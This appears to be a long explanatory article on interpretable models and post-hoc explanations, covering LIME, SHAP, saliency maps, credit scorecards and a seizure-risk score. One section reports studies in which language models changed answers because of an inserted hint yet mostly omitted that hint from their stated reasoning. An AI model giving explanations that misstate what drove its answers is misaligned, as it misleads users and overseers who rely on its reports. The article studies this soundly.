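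Recognising the class from the prototypes is also easier than understanding a particular match. In another study, *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who used ProtoPNet's explanations averaged 51.5% correct, which was not significantly better than guessing. Showing several training patches for each prototype instead of one, so that people could see what the patches had in common, raised accuracy to 62.1%.

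Newer designs haven't reliably made the matches more convincing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) asked people to compare 1,156 pairs of examples and choose the one in each pair where the prototype and the matching part of the new image were more alike. All but one of the later methods tested produced worse matches than ProtoPNet.

Prototypes can also be sentences. *ProtoryNet* (2020) compares each sentence of a review with typical sentences from the training data. The 111 people surveyed agreed with its matches more often than with those of an earlier method. Readers can usually say what two sentences have in common, which is harder with image patches, but the network may still have matched the sentences for another reason.

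### Do a language model's stated reasons explain its answers?

Without any special design, a language model can explain its answers in ordinary words that almost anyone can read. But these explanations may not be faithful, because a model trained to write plausible text can produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with an added hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. When researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

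The test can catch an unfaithful explanation but can't show that an explanation is complete, because a model may mention the hint and omit everything else that affected its answer. The test also becomes less useful as models improve, because newer models are misled by such hints less often, which leaves few changed answers to examine (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*). Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

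Another test, a version of the simulatability test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two phases. A reader first sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related one. The reader then sees the explanation and predicts again, so any improvement comes from the explanation.

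Mayne and colleagues express the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. If the explanation raises it from 75% to 82%, the gain is 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%. A negative gain means the explanations mislead the reader.

They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets. One question might describe a patient and ask whether he has heart disease, and the related question would change one or two details, such as his age. Five other language models acted as readers. The explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. The average gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

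Some explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction (7.7% of GPT-5.2's and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's). In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would still continue if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve.

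Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer contains information that an outside model's explanation lacks. They replaced the explanation with one written by a different company's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models. In all five model families, the models' own explanations worked slightly better than the outside ones. But the outside explanations provided around 90% of the gain, so most of it seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. Only the small remainder is evidence that a model can report on its own workings.

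A positive result on short patient descriptions may not carry over to messier tasks. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, gave readers no advantage. Training the models to explain themselves made their explanations more confident and specific, but often wrong. Explanations from the trained models helped weak readers but made strong readers less accurate.

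The readers in both studies were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human participants as well, with 50 questions and seven variations of each. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

Randomness limits what any explanation can achieve. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models can give different answers and reasons when asked the same question twice. Asking for an explanation can itself lower accuracy. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the variation in Qwen3-32B's answers limited even a perfect reader to a gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

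The reasons a language model gives for its answers can help a reader guess what it will do, at least on average and on some tasks. But they don't let anyone follow how it reached those answers, so the model is still a black box.

### Language models with a readable stage

Developers can also build a concept layer into a language model, as Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues did in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). To sort reviews, a network scores each one on concepts such as "complains about the service", and a weighted sum turns the scores into a label, much as in the bird model. A user can read and change the scores but can't see how the network computed them. The scores can also leak, as they do for images.

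Writing text is harder, because no manageable list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore placed a layer of unnamed numbers beside the concept layer and trained it to contain as little information as possible about the named concepts. A user can raise or lower a concept to change a few properties of the text, such as how positive its tone is. The unnamed numbers still have to supply most of the content, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model, which had 500 of them, so the user cannot follow why the model chose each word.

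A language model can prepare the inputs for a small, readable model that makes the predictions. Suppose a lender keeps written notes on each applicant. A language model answers fixed questions about the notes, such as "Does the applicant report losing a job?", and a scorecard adds points for each "yes". CHiLL, a system from 2023, uses this method on clinical notes. Experts write the questions, and a linear model combines the answers.

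A loan officer can read the whole scorecard and check each answer against the notes, but cannot see how the language model arrived at those answers. The model might infer a job loss from an applicant's address or style of writing, much as the bird models inferred wing colour from the species. Checking a sample of answers would catch many such errors if the notes contain the evidence. The lender would have to repeat the check after changing the language model, because a new version might answer differently even with the same scorecard.

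A language model can leave even less hidden if it only proposes rules for tabular data, such as "more than two late payments in the past six months". Ordinary software can check which applicants meet each condition, and an algorithm such as CORELS can then choose the best list from the proposed rules. The finished list makes predictions without the language model, so each prediction is as easy to follow as one from the Florida rule list. It may be unclear why the language model proposed some rules and overlooked others, and its choices could make the list less accurate, but the list would still show exactly how it makes each prediction.

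## Can a black box be explained afterwards instead?

The most accurate models for tables, images and text are now mostly black boxes, so developers often use them and rely on post-hoc explanations. Many of the programs that produce these explanations only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, so they work on almost any model, including one that another company built. Whether the explanations can replace an interpretable model depends on what the programs calculate, and the four most common kinds calculate different things.

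### Four kinds of explanation

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a simple model near one case:

1. It takes a case, such as one loan applicant, and makes many slightly altered copies.
2. It runs the black box on each copy.
3. It fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
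4. It reports the linear model's weights as the explanation.

In symbols, it looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_k \pi(z_k)\,\big(f(z_k) - g(z_k)\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the black box, each $z_k$ is an altered copy, and $\pi(z_k)$ is larger for closer copies.

The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose the black box is the loan scorecard described earlier, which adds a point when a borrower uses over 60% of her credit. The applicant uses 58%. If the copies range from 57% to 59%, they all get the same risk, and LIME gives credit use a weight of zero. If they range from 50% to 66%, some cross the threshold, and the weight is positive. Each weight is a reasonable summary over its own range, but an applicant who sees only one weight doesn't know the range.

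Shapley values divide a prediction among the features. The formula comes from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a group of features without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are available. The bracket is the change in the prediction from adding feature $i$ to the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction from adding feature $i$, taken over all these orderings.

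Suppose that a model predicts a risk of 0.1 unless features A and B are both present, when it predicts 0.5. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from adding A | Change from adding B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two Shapley values, 0.2 each, add up to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.1. Removing either feature would remove the whole 0.4 and lower the borrower's risk to 0.1, but if she sees 0.2 next to feature A, she will probably think that removing A would lower her risk only to 0.3. That would be true of a different model that starts at 0.1 and adds 0.2 for each feature, which would have the same Shapley values. The borrower can't tell from the values which model she is dealing with.

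Real features such as income can't be absent, so SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, fills the gaps with values from other people's records and averages the predictions. The credit each feature gets depends on which people are used. If everyone in the comparison group has B but not A, then A gets the whole 0.4 and B gets nothing, because B doesn't distinguish the borrower from the group.

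Sejong Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, objects that LIME and SHAP hide such joint effects in the scores of single features, and proposes a method that reports them separately. With a comparison group that has neither feature, this method would give 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and −0.4 to the pair. The borrower could then see how much each removal would achieve. However, Oh takes a negative pair term to mean that the features restrain each other, whereas here they have an effect only together.

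A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a case that would alter the decision:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x \rVert \quad \text{such that } x' \text{ gets a different decision from } x$$

Sandra Wachter and colleagues popularised counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would alter a decision, in 2017. If a lender rejects everyone with a risk of 50% or more on the scorecard, the applicant with three points fails. She would pass with six more months of credit history, or with one late payment instead of two. Which change counts as smaller, and therefore which explanation she receives, depends on how the developer's chosen distance measure compares months with late payments.

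Saliency maps, used mainly for images, colour each pixel according to how strongly it affects the score for a class, such as "husky". The simplest kind uses the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_j$, which measures how much the score would change if pixel $j$ became very slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, such as a black image, turns it gradually into the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way. Its values, like Shapley values, sum to the difference between the predictions for the real image and the baseline. Developers also use all three methods on tables and text.

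### Must an explanation be unfaithful?

Rudin argues that no explanation can match a black box everywhere, because if one did, the developer could use it instead of the black box. An explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users usually can't tell which. Rudin thinks a simple model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong often enough to undermine trust in both models. In a study of 200 people, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found that the correctness of explanations affected how well people predicted a model's decisions, but not at every level of correctness.

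An explanation can also reproduce a black box's predictions while relying on features it doesn't use. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a rule based on race could imitate the model fairly well. A defendant might then read that the model predicts his arrest because he is black, although the model isn't given his race. Rudin believes a well-known accusation of racial bias against COMPAS made this mistake. She would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

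Some explanations leave out too much to be useful even when they are accurate. A saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". People rarely notice this because researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label.

Her argument about matching the black box works well against explanations that stand in for the whole model, such as the decision trees that TREPAN extracted from neural networks, but many explanations cover much less. "The bank would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher" is a claim about one applicant and one change. Anyone with access to the model can check it by submitting the altered application. The claim omits nearly everything about the model but can still be completely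 accurate about that change, so an explanation can be faithful to the model without being a replacement for it.

But an accurate answer to a narrow question may tell the applicant very little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes this idea precise. A rejection lets the applicant rule out every decision function the bank might be using that would have approved her. An explanation is informative only if it lets her rule out more. The paper conjectures that useful explanations of this kind exist for every case only when the decision function is already simple.

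Suppose the bank's model would approve the applicant with $5,000 more income but reject her with $6,000 more. It is true that $5,000 more would get her approved, but she can't rely on this counterfactual to plan unless she also knows that the predicted risk never rises with income. A counterfactual for a single case doesn't establish that, but a monotonic constraint on the model would.

A partial explanation is therefore useful if it answers its reader's question and the model is regular enough for the answer to apply beyond a single point. Researchers have tested whether popular methods meet these conditions, and the results are mostly discouraging.

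### Explanations that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

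The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients. They used data on 4,937 defendants and 1,000 loan applicants, as well as news stories and photographs. For each pair of methods, they measured how much the lists of the most important features overlapped:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Here $\text{top}_k(E)$ is the set of the $k$ most important features in explanation $E$. If two methods each list five features and have three in common, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the features to have the same rank or the same direction of effect.

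For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but the data have only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. On the news stories, where each word is a feature, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1, which means that fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists.

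For photographs, agreement between the methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP divided each picture into the same large patches, and their rankings of those patches had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

The methods may be measuring different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. The results on tables support this. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Suppose a risk score is 3 × late payments + 0.1 × percentage of credit used, and a borrower has one late payment and uses 58% of her credit. Late payments have the larger gradient, 3 against 0.1, but credit use contributes more to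 her score, 5.8 points against 3. Both rankings are correct, because the gradients show the effect of a small change while the products show how much of the score each feature accounts for.

Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 data scientists and researchers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more often, and its 2023 experiments make the amount of disagreement a setting that developers can control. Agreement would make explanations easier to use, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

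Readers can also be misled when they treat an explanation of a model as a description of the world. According to *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024), popular methods systematically give importance to features that have no relationship with the outcome. This can happen even when the explanation describes the model correctly. For example, if a warm room raises a thermometer's reading, a model might subtract the effect of room temperature before predicting whether a patient has a fever. An explanation would then be right to say that the model uses room temperature, even though room temperature has nothing to do with illness. A readable linear model would also give room temperature a weight, so interpretable models can cause the same confusion.

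### Saliency maps from random networks

A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so a saliency map that explains the network should change when the weights do. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once, layer by layer until all were random, or in a single layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared the maps of a network trained on images with shuffled labels with those of a normally trained network.

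*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were found to be insensitive to both the weights and the training data. A network with random weights can't recognise a husky, so if its saliency map looks like the trained network's, the map can't explain how the trained network recognises one. Rudin notes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which would make a map look sensible whatever the network has learned.

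Not every saliency method fails in this way. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested eight methods and found that all those that use unmodified gradients responded to random weights. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to nearly zero as soon as the researchers randomised the last layer.

The test also has weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its results depend on the images and the task. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another the digit. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network needed, and the maps clearly differed from those of a random network. A method can therefore fail the original test and still be informative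 on another task. Passing isn't strong evidence either, because a map may change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. For ordinary photographs, nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

### What Shapley values can't show

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have two mathematical properties that researchers often count in their favour. They are complete, meaning the values they assign to features add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. They are also linear, so if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with both properties can be no better than guessing at predicting what would happen if a feature changed.

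Suppose a model predicts risk from income alone, an applicant's predicted risk is 0.3 and the average is 0.2. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The applicant can learn from this that her risk is above average, but not whether earning more would lower it, because the model's curve could be rising, flat or falling at her income.

The general proof extends this idea to many features. Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour of the model near the applicant and any Shapley value, and construct a model that has both. They leave the model unchanged near her and alter it elsewhere until the average produces the required value. For a user who wants to know whether risk rises or falls with income, it follows that

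$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models in which the risk rises, and sensitivity is the lowest such probability among models in which it falls. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based only on the Shapley values can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem applies when the black box comes from a flexible family, such as neural networks, and the comparison group includes people who differ enough from the applicant. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. It also rules out only a guarantee, so SHAP could still work well on the networks people train.

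Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal which direction of change in a feature raises a model's prediction, and whether the feature matters much at all. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 test cases per data set, they varied individual features by up to 10% of their range in each direction and recorded how the prediction changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better, probably because they describe the model's behaviour for inputs close to the test case. On images, every method was close to guessing.

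These results count against using Shapley values to advise a borrower on what to change. They don't show that the values are a wrong way to divide a prediction among features, but few borrowers want to know how it is divided.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

A rejected applicant may want to challenge the decision instead of changing her circumstances. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that she needs different information for each. Advice on getting a better decision next time takes the bank's current decision as given, but to contest that decision she has to find an error in it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, add that the two sides in such disputes usually have opposing interests, so a model's owner may manipulate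 the explanation.

Three researchers in Munich and Tübingen have examined whether even an honest explanation could reveal an error. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define the correct decision as

$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(Y=1 \mid X=x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a loan, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, $x$ is her true record, and $\tau$ is the probability of repayment the bank requires. The bank doesn't know her actual probability of repayment, so it uses a model's estimate, and its copy of her record may contain mistakes. A decision is wrong in this sense if it differs from $d(x)$. The bank can therefore be correct to approve a loan to someone who later defaults because of bad luck.

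They then assume that the applicant has a sound intuition about lending and that an explanation conflicts with it:

- **Counterfactuals.** The applicant learns that the bank would have approved her with $100 more income. If two such similar people should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong. But the mistake could be the approval of the person with $100 more.
- **LIME.** The weights suggest that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, which makes no sense. If LIME's linear model fits closely enough, some of the model's estimates near her must be inaccurate. Her own estimate may be fine, or slightly off without affecting the decision.
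- **Anchors.** This method finds a short rule, such as "no savings and two late payments", under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar people. The applicant knows that her secure job is a good enough reason to lend to her. If enough of those people have both the job and the late payments, the model must be misjudging some of them, but not necessarily her.

In every case the applicant can show only that the model makes an error somewhere near her. Most models make errors near most people, so this gives the bank little reason to reverse its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Shapley values only in a footnote, where they conclude that a version designed for counterfactuals can't reliably detect even a nearby inaccuracy, because it depends on predictions for people very different from the applicant.

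They propose three better kinds of evidence. The applicant could show that the bank used incorrect information about her, and that the model would approve her with the right information. She could offer relevant facts that the model didn't consider. Or she could learn that other models, equally well supported by the data, disagree about her. Suppose the bank could have chosen any of 100 such models, of which 70 would reject her and 30 would approve her. If she deserves the loan, 70 are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This figure describes the bank's procedure and doesn't prove that the rejection was a mistake, but it is a good reason to look at her case again.

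An interpretable model such as a scorecard would let the applicant recalculate her points and notice a wrong entry, which is a real advantage. But it wouldn't settle the matter either, because it might still misjudge her, and an equally accurate scorecard might have approved her.

Both groups of researchers suggest letting people test a limited number of altered applications on the model. If the applicant suspects that the bank has an old salary on file, she could then enter the current one and see whether the decision changes. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already entitle her to this.

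### Where post-hoc explanations work

Counterfactuals are much better suited to giving advice. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. She doesn't need to understand the whole model to act on this, and the employer can check the claim before sending it. The advice is useful only if she can make the change and the employer still uses a similar model when she reapplies. Developers can restrict the search for counterfactuals to realistic changes, which excludes impossible ones such as becoming younger.

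In debugging, an explanation can suggest what to test. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a hiring model where an explanation marks the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" as important. An engineer can delete the word from many applications and see whether the scores change. Fairness tests require someone to choose the groups in advance, whereas an explanation may reveal a problem nobody had thought of. If the explanation is wrong, the engineer loses some time, but no applicant is rejected because of it.

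Researchers use post-hoc explanations to find stretches of a genetic sequence that may be responsible for producing a protein, and then test those stretches in the laboratory. Madsen and colleagues suggest that post-hoc methods suit cases like this, where an experiment can verify the result, and that interpretable models are preferable for critical decisions.

Post-hoc methods may also be more reliable than a language model's own account of its reasons. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared the two on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Across three language models and ten data sets, the models' own explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Established post-hoc methods were significantly more trustworthy but required too much computing to be practical. The researchers'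 hybrid method starts its search for an explanation from the model's own, and reaches similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computing.

Some newer methods come with guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a user can find out whether a feature matters near a case by changing it at random and running the model again. If the feature has no effect, the test never reports one. If it can change the prediction by at least $\varepsilon$, the probability of detecting this is at least

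$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $\delta$ is the largest change to the feature, and $L$ limits how fast the prediction can change. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the effect of a single feature about 92% of the time. Testing ten features jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes about 20,000 runs. The guarantee also requires a known value of $L$, which may be very large for a neural network.

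Madsen and colleagues describe other approaches that change the model itself, either to make it easy to measure how faithful its explanations are or to train it until they become faithful. For example, developers could train a network on records with some features missing, then delete the features that an explanation marks as important and check that the prediction changes more than when they delete others. Such methods are less convenient than explaining a finished model, but they don't require the whole model to be readable.

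The philosophical defence of post-hoc explanations is that an approximation can justify understanding if its limits are known. In *Position*, a paper about scientific uses of machine learning, Nick Oh compares these explanations with those of human experts. Studies have found that what experts pay attention to often differs from the reasoning they report, yet people trust experts who are reliably right. Scientists also learn from simplified models they know are partly false. Oh concludes that an explanation doesn't have to reproduce a model's workings, as long as researchers state where it applies and test what it suggests.

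This is a reasonable answer to the demand for perfect faithfulness, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. Oh considers only accessible models used in science, and excludes explanation methods that do no better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues found that users can't tell in advance which methods those are unless they know a good deal about the model and the data. A biologist can discover that an explanation was misleading when an experiment fails, but a rejected borrower has no comparable test unless the lender lets her try altered applications on the model.

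## Where are interpretable models used in practice?

Lenders, hospitals and courts all use scorecards, which are models that add up points. Lenders have relied on them for decades. Hospitals use many that doctors designed by hand and a few produced by machine learning. American courts use some simple public scores, but the owner of COMPAS, the best-known court score, has kept its calculations secret.

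### Credit scores

FICO built its first credit score in the 1960s with a statistical method older than logistic regression. A FICO employee says this in AI Loves Data's *Solving Explainable AI Challenges For The FICO Score* and calls the score probably the most scrutinised model in the world. Logistic regression later became the usual way to build credit scorecards, and *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) still treats it as the industry benchmark.

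The staff who build and check a credit scorecard are its main readers. They can see how many points each entry earns, so they can tell a rejected applicant what counted most against her. Borrowers normally see only their total and a few reasons, because FICO doesn't publish its full formula. A scorecard that the company can interpret can therefore still be a black box to its customers.

FICO explains why it stays close to scorecards in *How to Build Credit Risk Models Using AI and Machine Learning*. It argues that lenders in many markets must be able to explain how they scored a customer, and that nobody should use a model without understanding the relationships it has learned. It also warns that applicants can easily manipulate some new kinds of data, such as their social media activity.

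Staying with scorecards meant giving up some performance. In Computer Weekly's *Combining machine learning and scorecards to assess credit risk*, a FICO author reports that a combination of many small trees outperformed the company's scorecard. But the combination could have thousands of trees and tens of thousands of parameters, and it couldn't show the reasons for a particular score. FICO considered it impractical.

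FICO's solution was to let the trees guide the design of the scorecard. FICO presented this method at a conference in 2018, and it has two stages:

1. An algorithm fits a flexible model to past loans without any restrictions, to find the patterns that predict default.
2. Developers convert this model into a set of scorecards, losing as little information as possible. They restrict the points to meet legal and operational requirements.

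Each scorecard in the set covers a different group of borrowers. For example, people with a short credit history might have one scorecard and people with past defaults another. A late payment can then earn different points in each group, which isn't possible with a single scorecard. According to FICO, the results are often significantly better than those of traditional scorecards.

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* similarly proposes training a black box, ranking the features with SHAP and using only the top ones to train an interpretable model, such as an Explainable Boosting Machine. SHAP's weaknesses do less harm here than in a letter explaining a lending decision to a borrower. A bad ranking could leave out a useful feature and make the final model less accurate, but people could still see how that model works.

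It is harder to tell how many lenders have gone further and adopted boosted trees with post-hoc explanations. Equifax's *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring* describes lenders looking beyond logistic regression to neural networks, but Equifax sells such models. Some of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed worked at finance companies, so at least some firms in the industry use post-hoc explanations. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 299 of 300 surveyed banks used AI in credit and risk decisions. But that figure combines chatbots, AI agents and ordinary predictive models, so it doesn't show how many banks have replaced their scorecards.

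### Raising a score without becoming a better risk

Applicants who know how a score works can sometimes raise it without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose a woman owes $3,100 on credit cards with a total limit of $5,000. She is using 62% of her credit, so the invented loan scorecard gives her a risk point for using more than 60%. If the card company raises her limit to $5,500, she is using 56% and loses the point, although she still owes $3,100. If she also has two late payments and a short credit history, losing the point lowers her predicted risk from 73.1% to 50%.

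A higher credit limit may help the lender predict repayment if card companies raise limits only for customers they have checked. But if many borrowers ask for increases just to improve their scores, low credit use becomes a weaker sign that someone will repay. The lender's predictions then get worse until it refits the model.

Rudin advises designing a better score instead of keeping the score secret. The lender could, for example, measure card debt as a share of income instead of as a share of the credit limit. If the lender verifies incomes, applicants can improve that ratio only by owing less or earning more. The new ratio might predict default less well, though, so the lender would have to test it.

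Hiding the formula wouldn't solve the problem. A boosted tree model that used the same feature would probably also give a better score for a higher limit, and borrowers could discover this from brokers or by trial and error. Secrecy mainly slows them down, and it puts applicants without good advice at a disadvantage.

### A seizure score in intensive care

Doctors have designed hundreds of medical scorecards by hand, according to Rudin. 2HELPS2B is one of the best-documented scorecards that an algorithm learned from data and hospitals then adopted. It predicts seizures in very ill patients, who are often confused or comatose and may have seizures without any outward sign. Only an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can detect these seizures. Continuous EEG monitoring is expensive and specialists must read the recordings, so hospitals have to decide whom to monitor and for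 how long.

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built the score from 5,427 recordings at three American hospitals. They gave the RiskSLIM algorithm about two dozen candidate variables and allowed it to use at most six. An EEG specialist adds up the points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
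| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |

The name 2HELPS2B is a memory aid for these findings. The points convert to risks as in the loan example, so a patient with three points has a predicted risk of 50%.

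Limiting 2HELPS2B to six variables and whole-number points made it slightly less accurate. A regression with 21 variables and unrounded weights had an AUC of 0.837 and predicted risks that were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.819 and 2.7 points for 2HELPS2B. But when the researchers used standard regression methods to build an equally simple score, its predicted risks were off by 8.9 points.

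Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then tested it on the past records of 2,111 other patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium. The AUC was 0.804, and the predicted risks were off by 4.0 points. The table shows the predicted risks and the share of patients who had seizures:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
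|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Original recordings | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| New patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The predictions are close except at two points, where the score underestimates the risk in both groups. Doctors who know this can allow for it. *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, a separate test, found a similar AUC of 0.81.

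The researchers also calculated the score from only the first hour of each recording, leaving out patients who had already had a seizure by then. Of the remaining patients, 3.1% of those with no points had a seizure later. The researchers recommended stopping monitoring after one hour for patients with no points, after 12 hours for those with one point, and after at least 24 hours for those with two or more.

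### What changed in hospitals

In *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, Kingery reports the developers' results from the scorecard's first year of use at two hospitals. Monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6%, enough to monitor nearly three times as many patients with the same equipment. The developers estimated savings of $6.1 million.

Independent results are more modest. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, introduced the score at three hospital campuses in Texas. They added a template to the electronic records, trained the specialists and sent them reminders. This table shows the average hours of monitoring for patients with low scores:

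| Points | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26 | 24 |

The team reports an overall reduction of 22.5%, short of its 30% goal. The 22.5% matches the drop from December, the last month before the change, to February, the best month after it. The average for all the months after the change is about a sixth lower than the average for all the months before.

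Doctors departed furthest from the advice for patients with no points, whom they monitored for 16 hours instead of the recommended one. Some of the longest recordings were of patients who had survived a cardiac arrest. Valaparla and colleagues suggest that these patients' doctors may have been using the EEG to judge the chances of recovery, which 2HELPS2B wasn't designed to do. If so, they had a good reason not to follow the score, even if they understood it.

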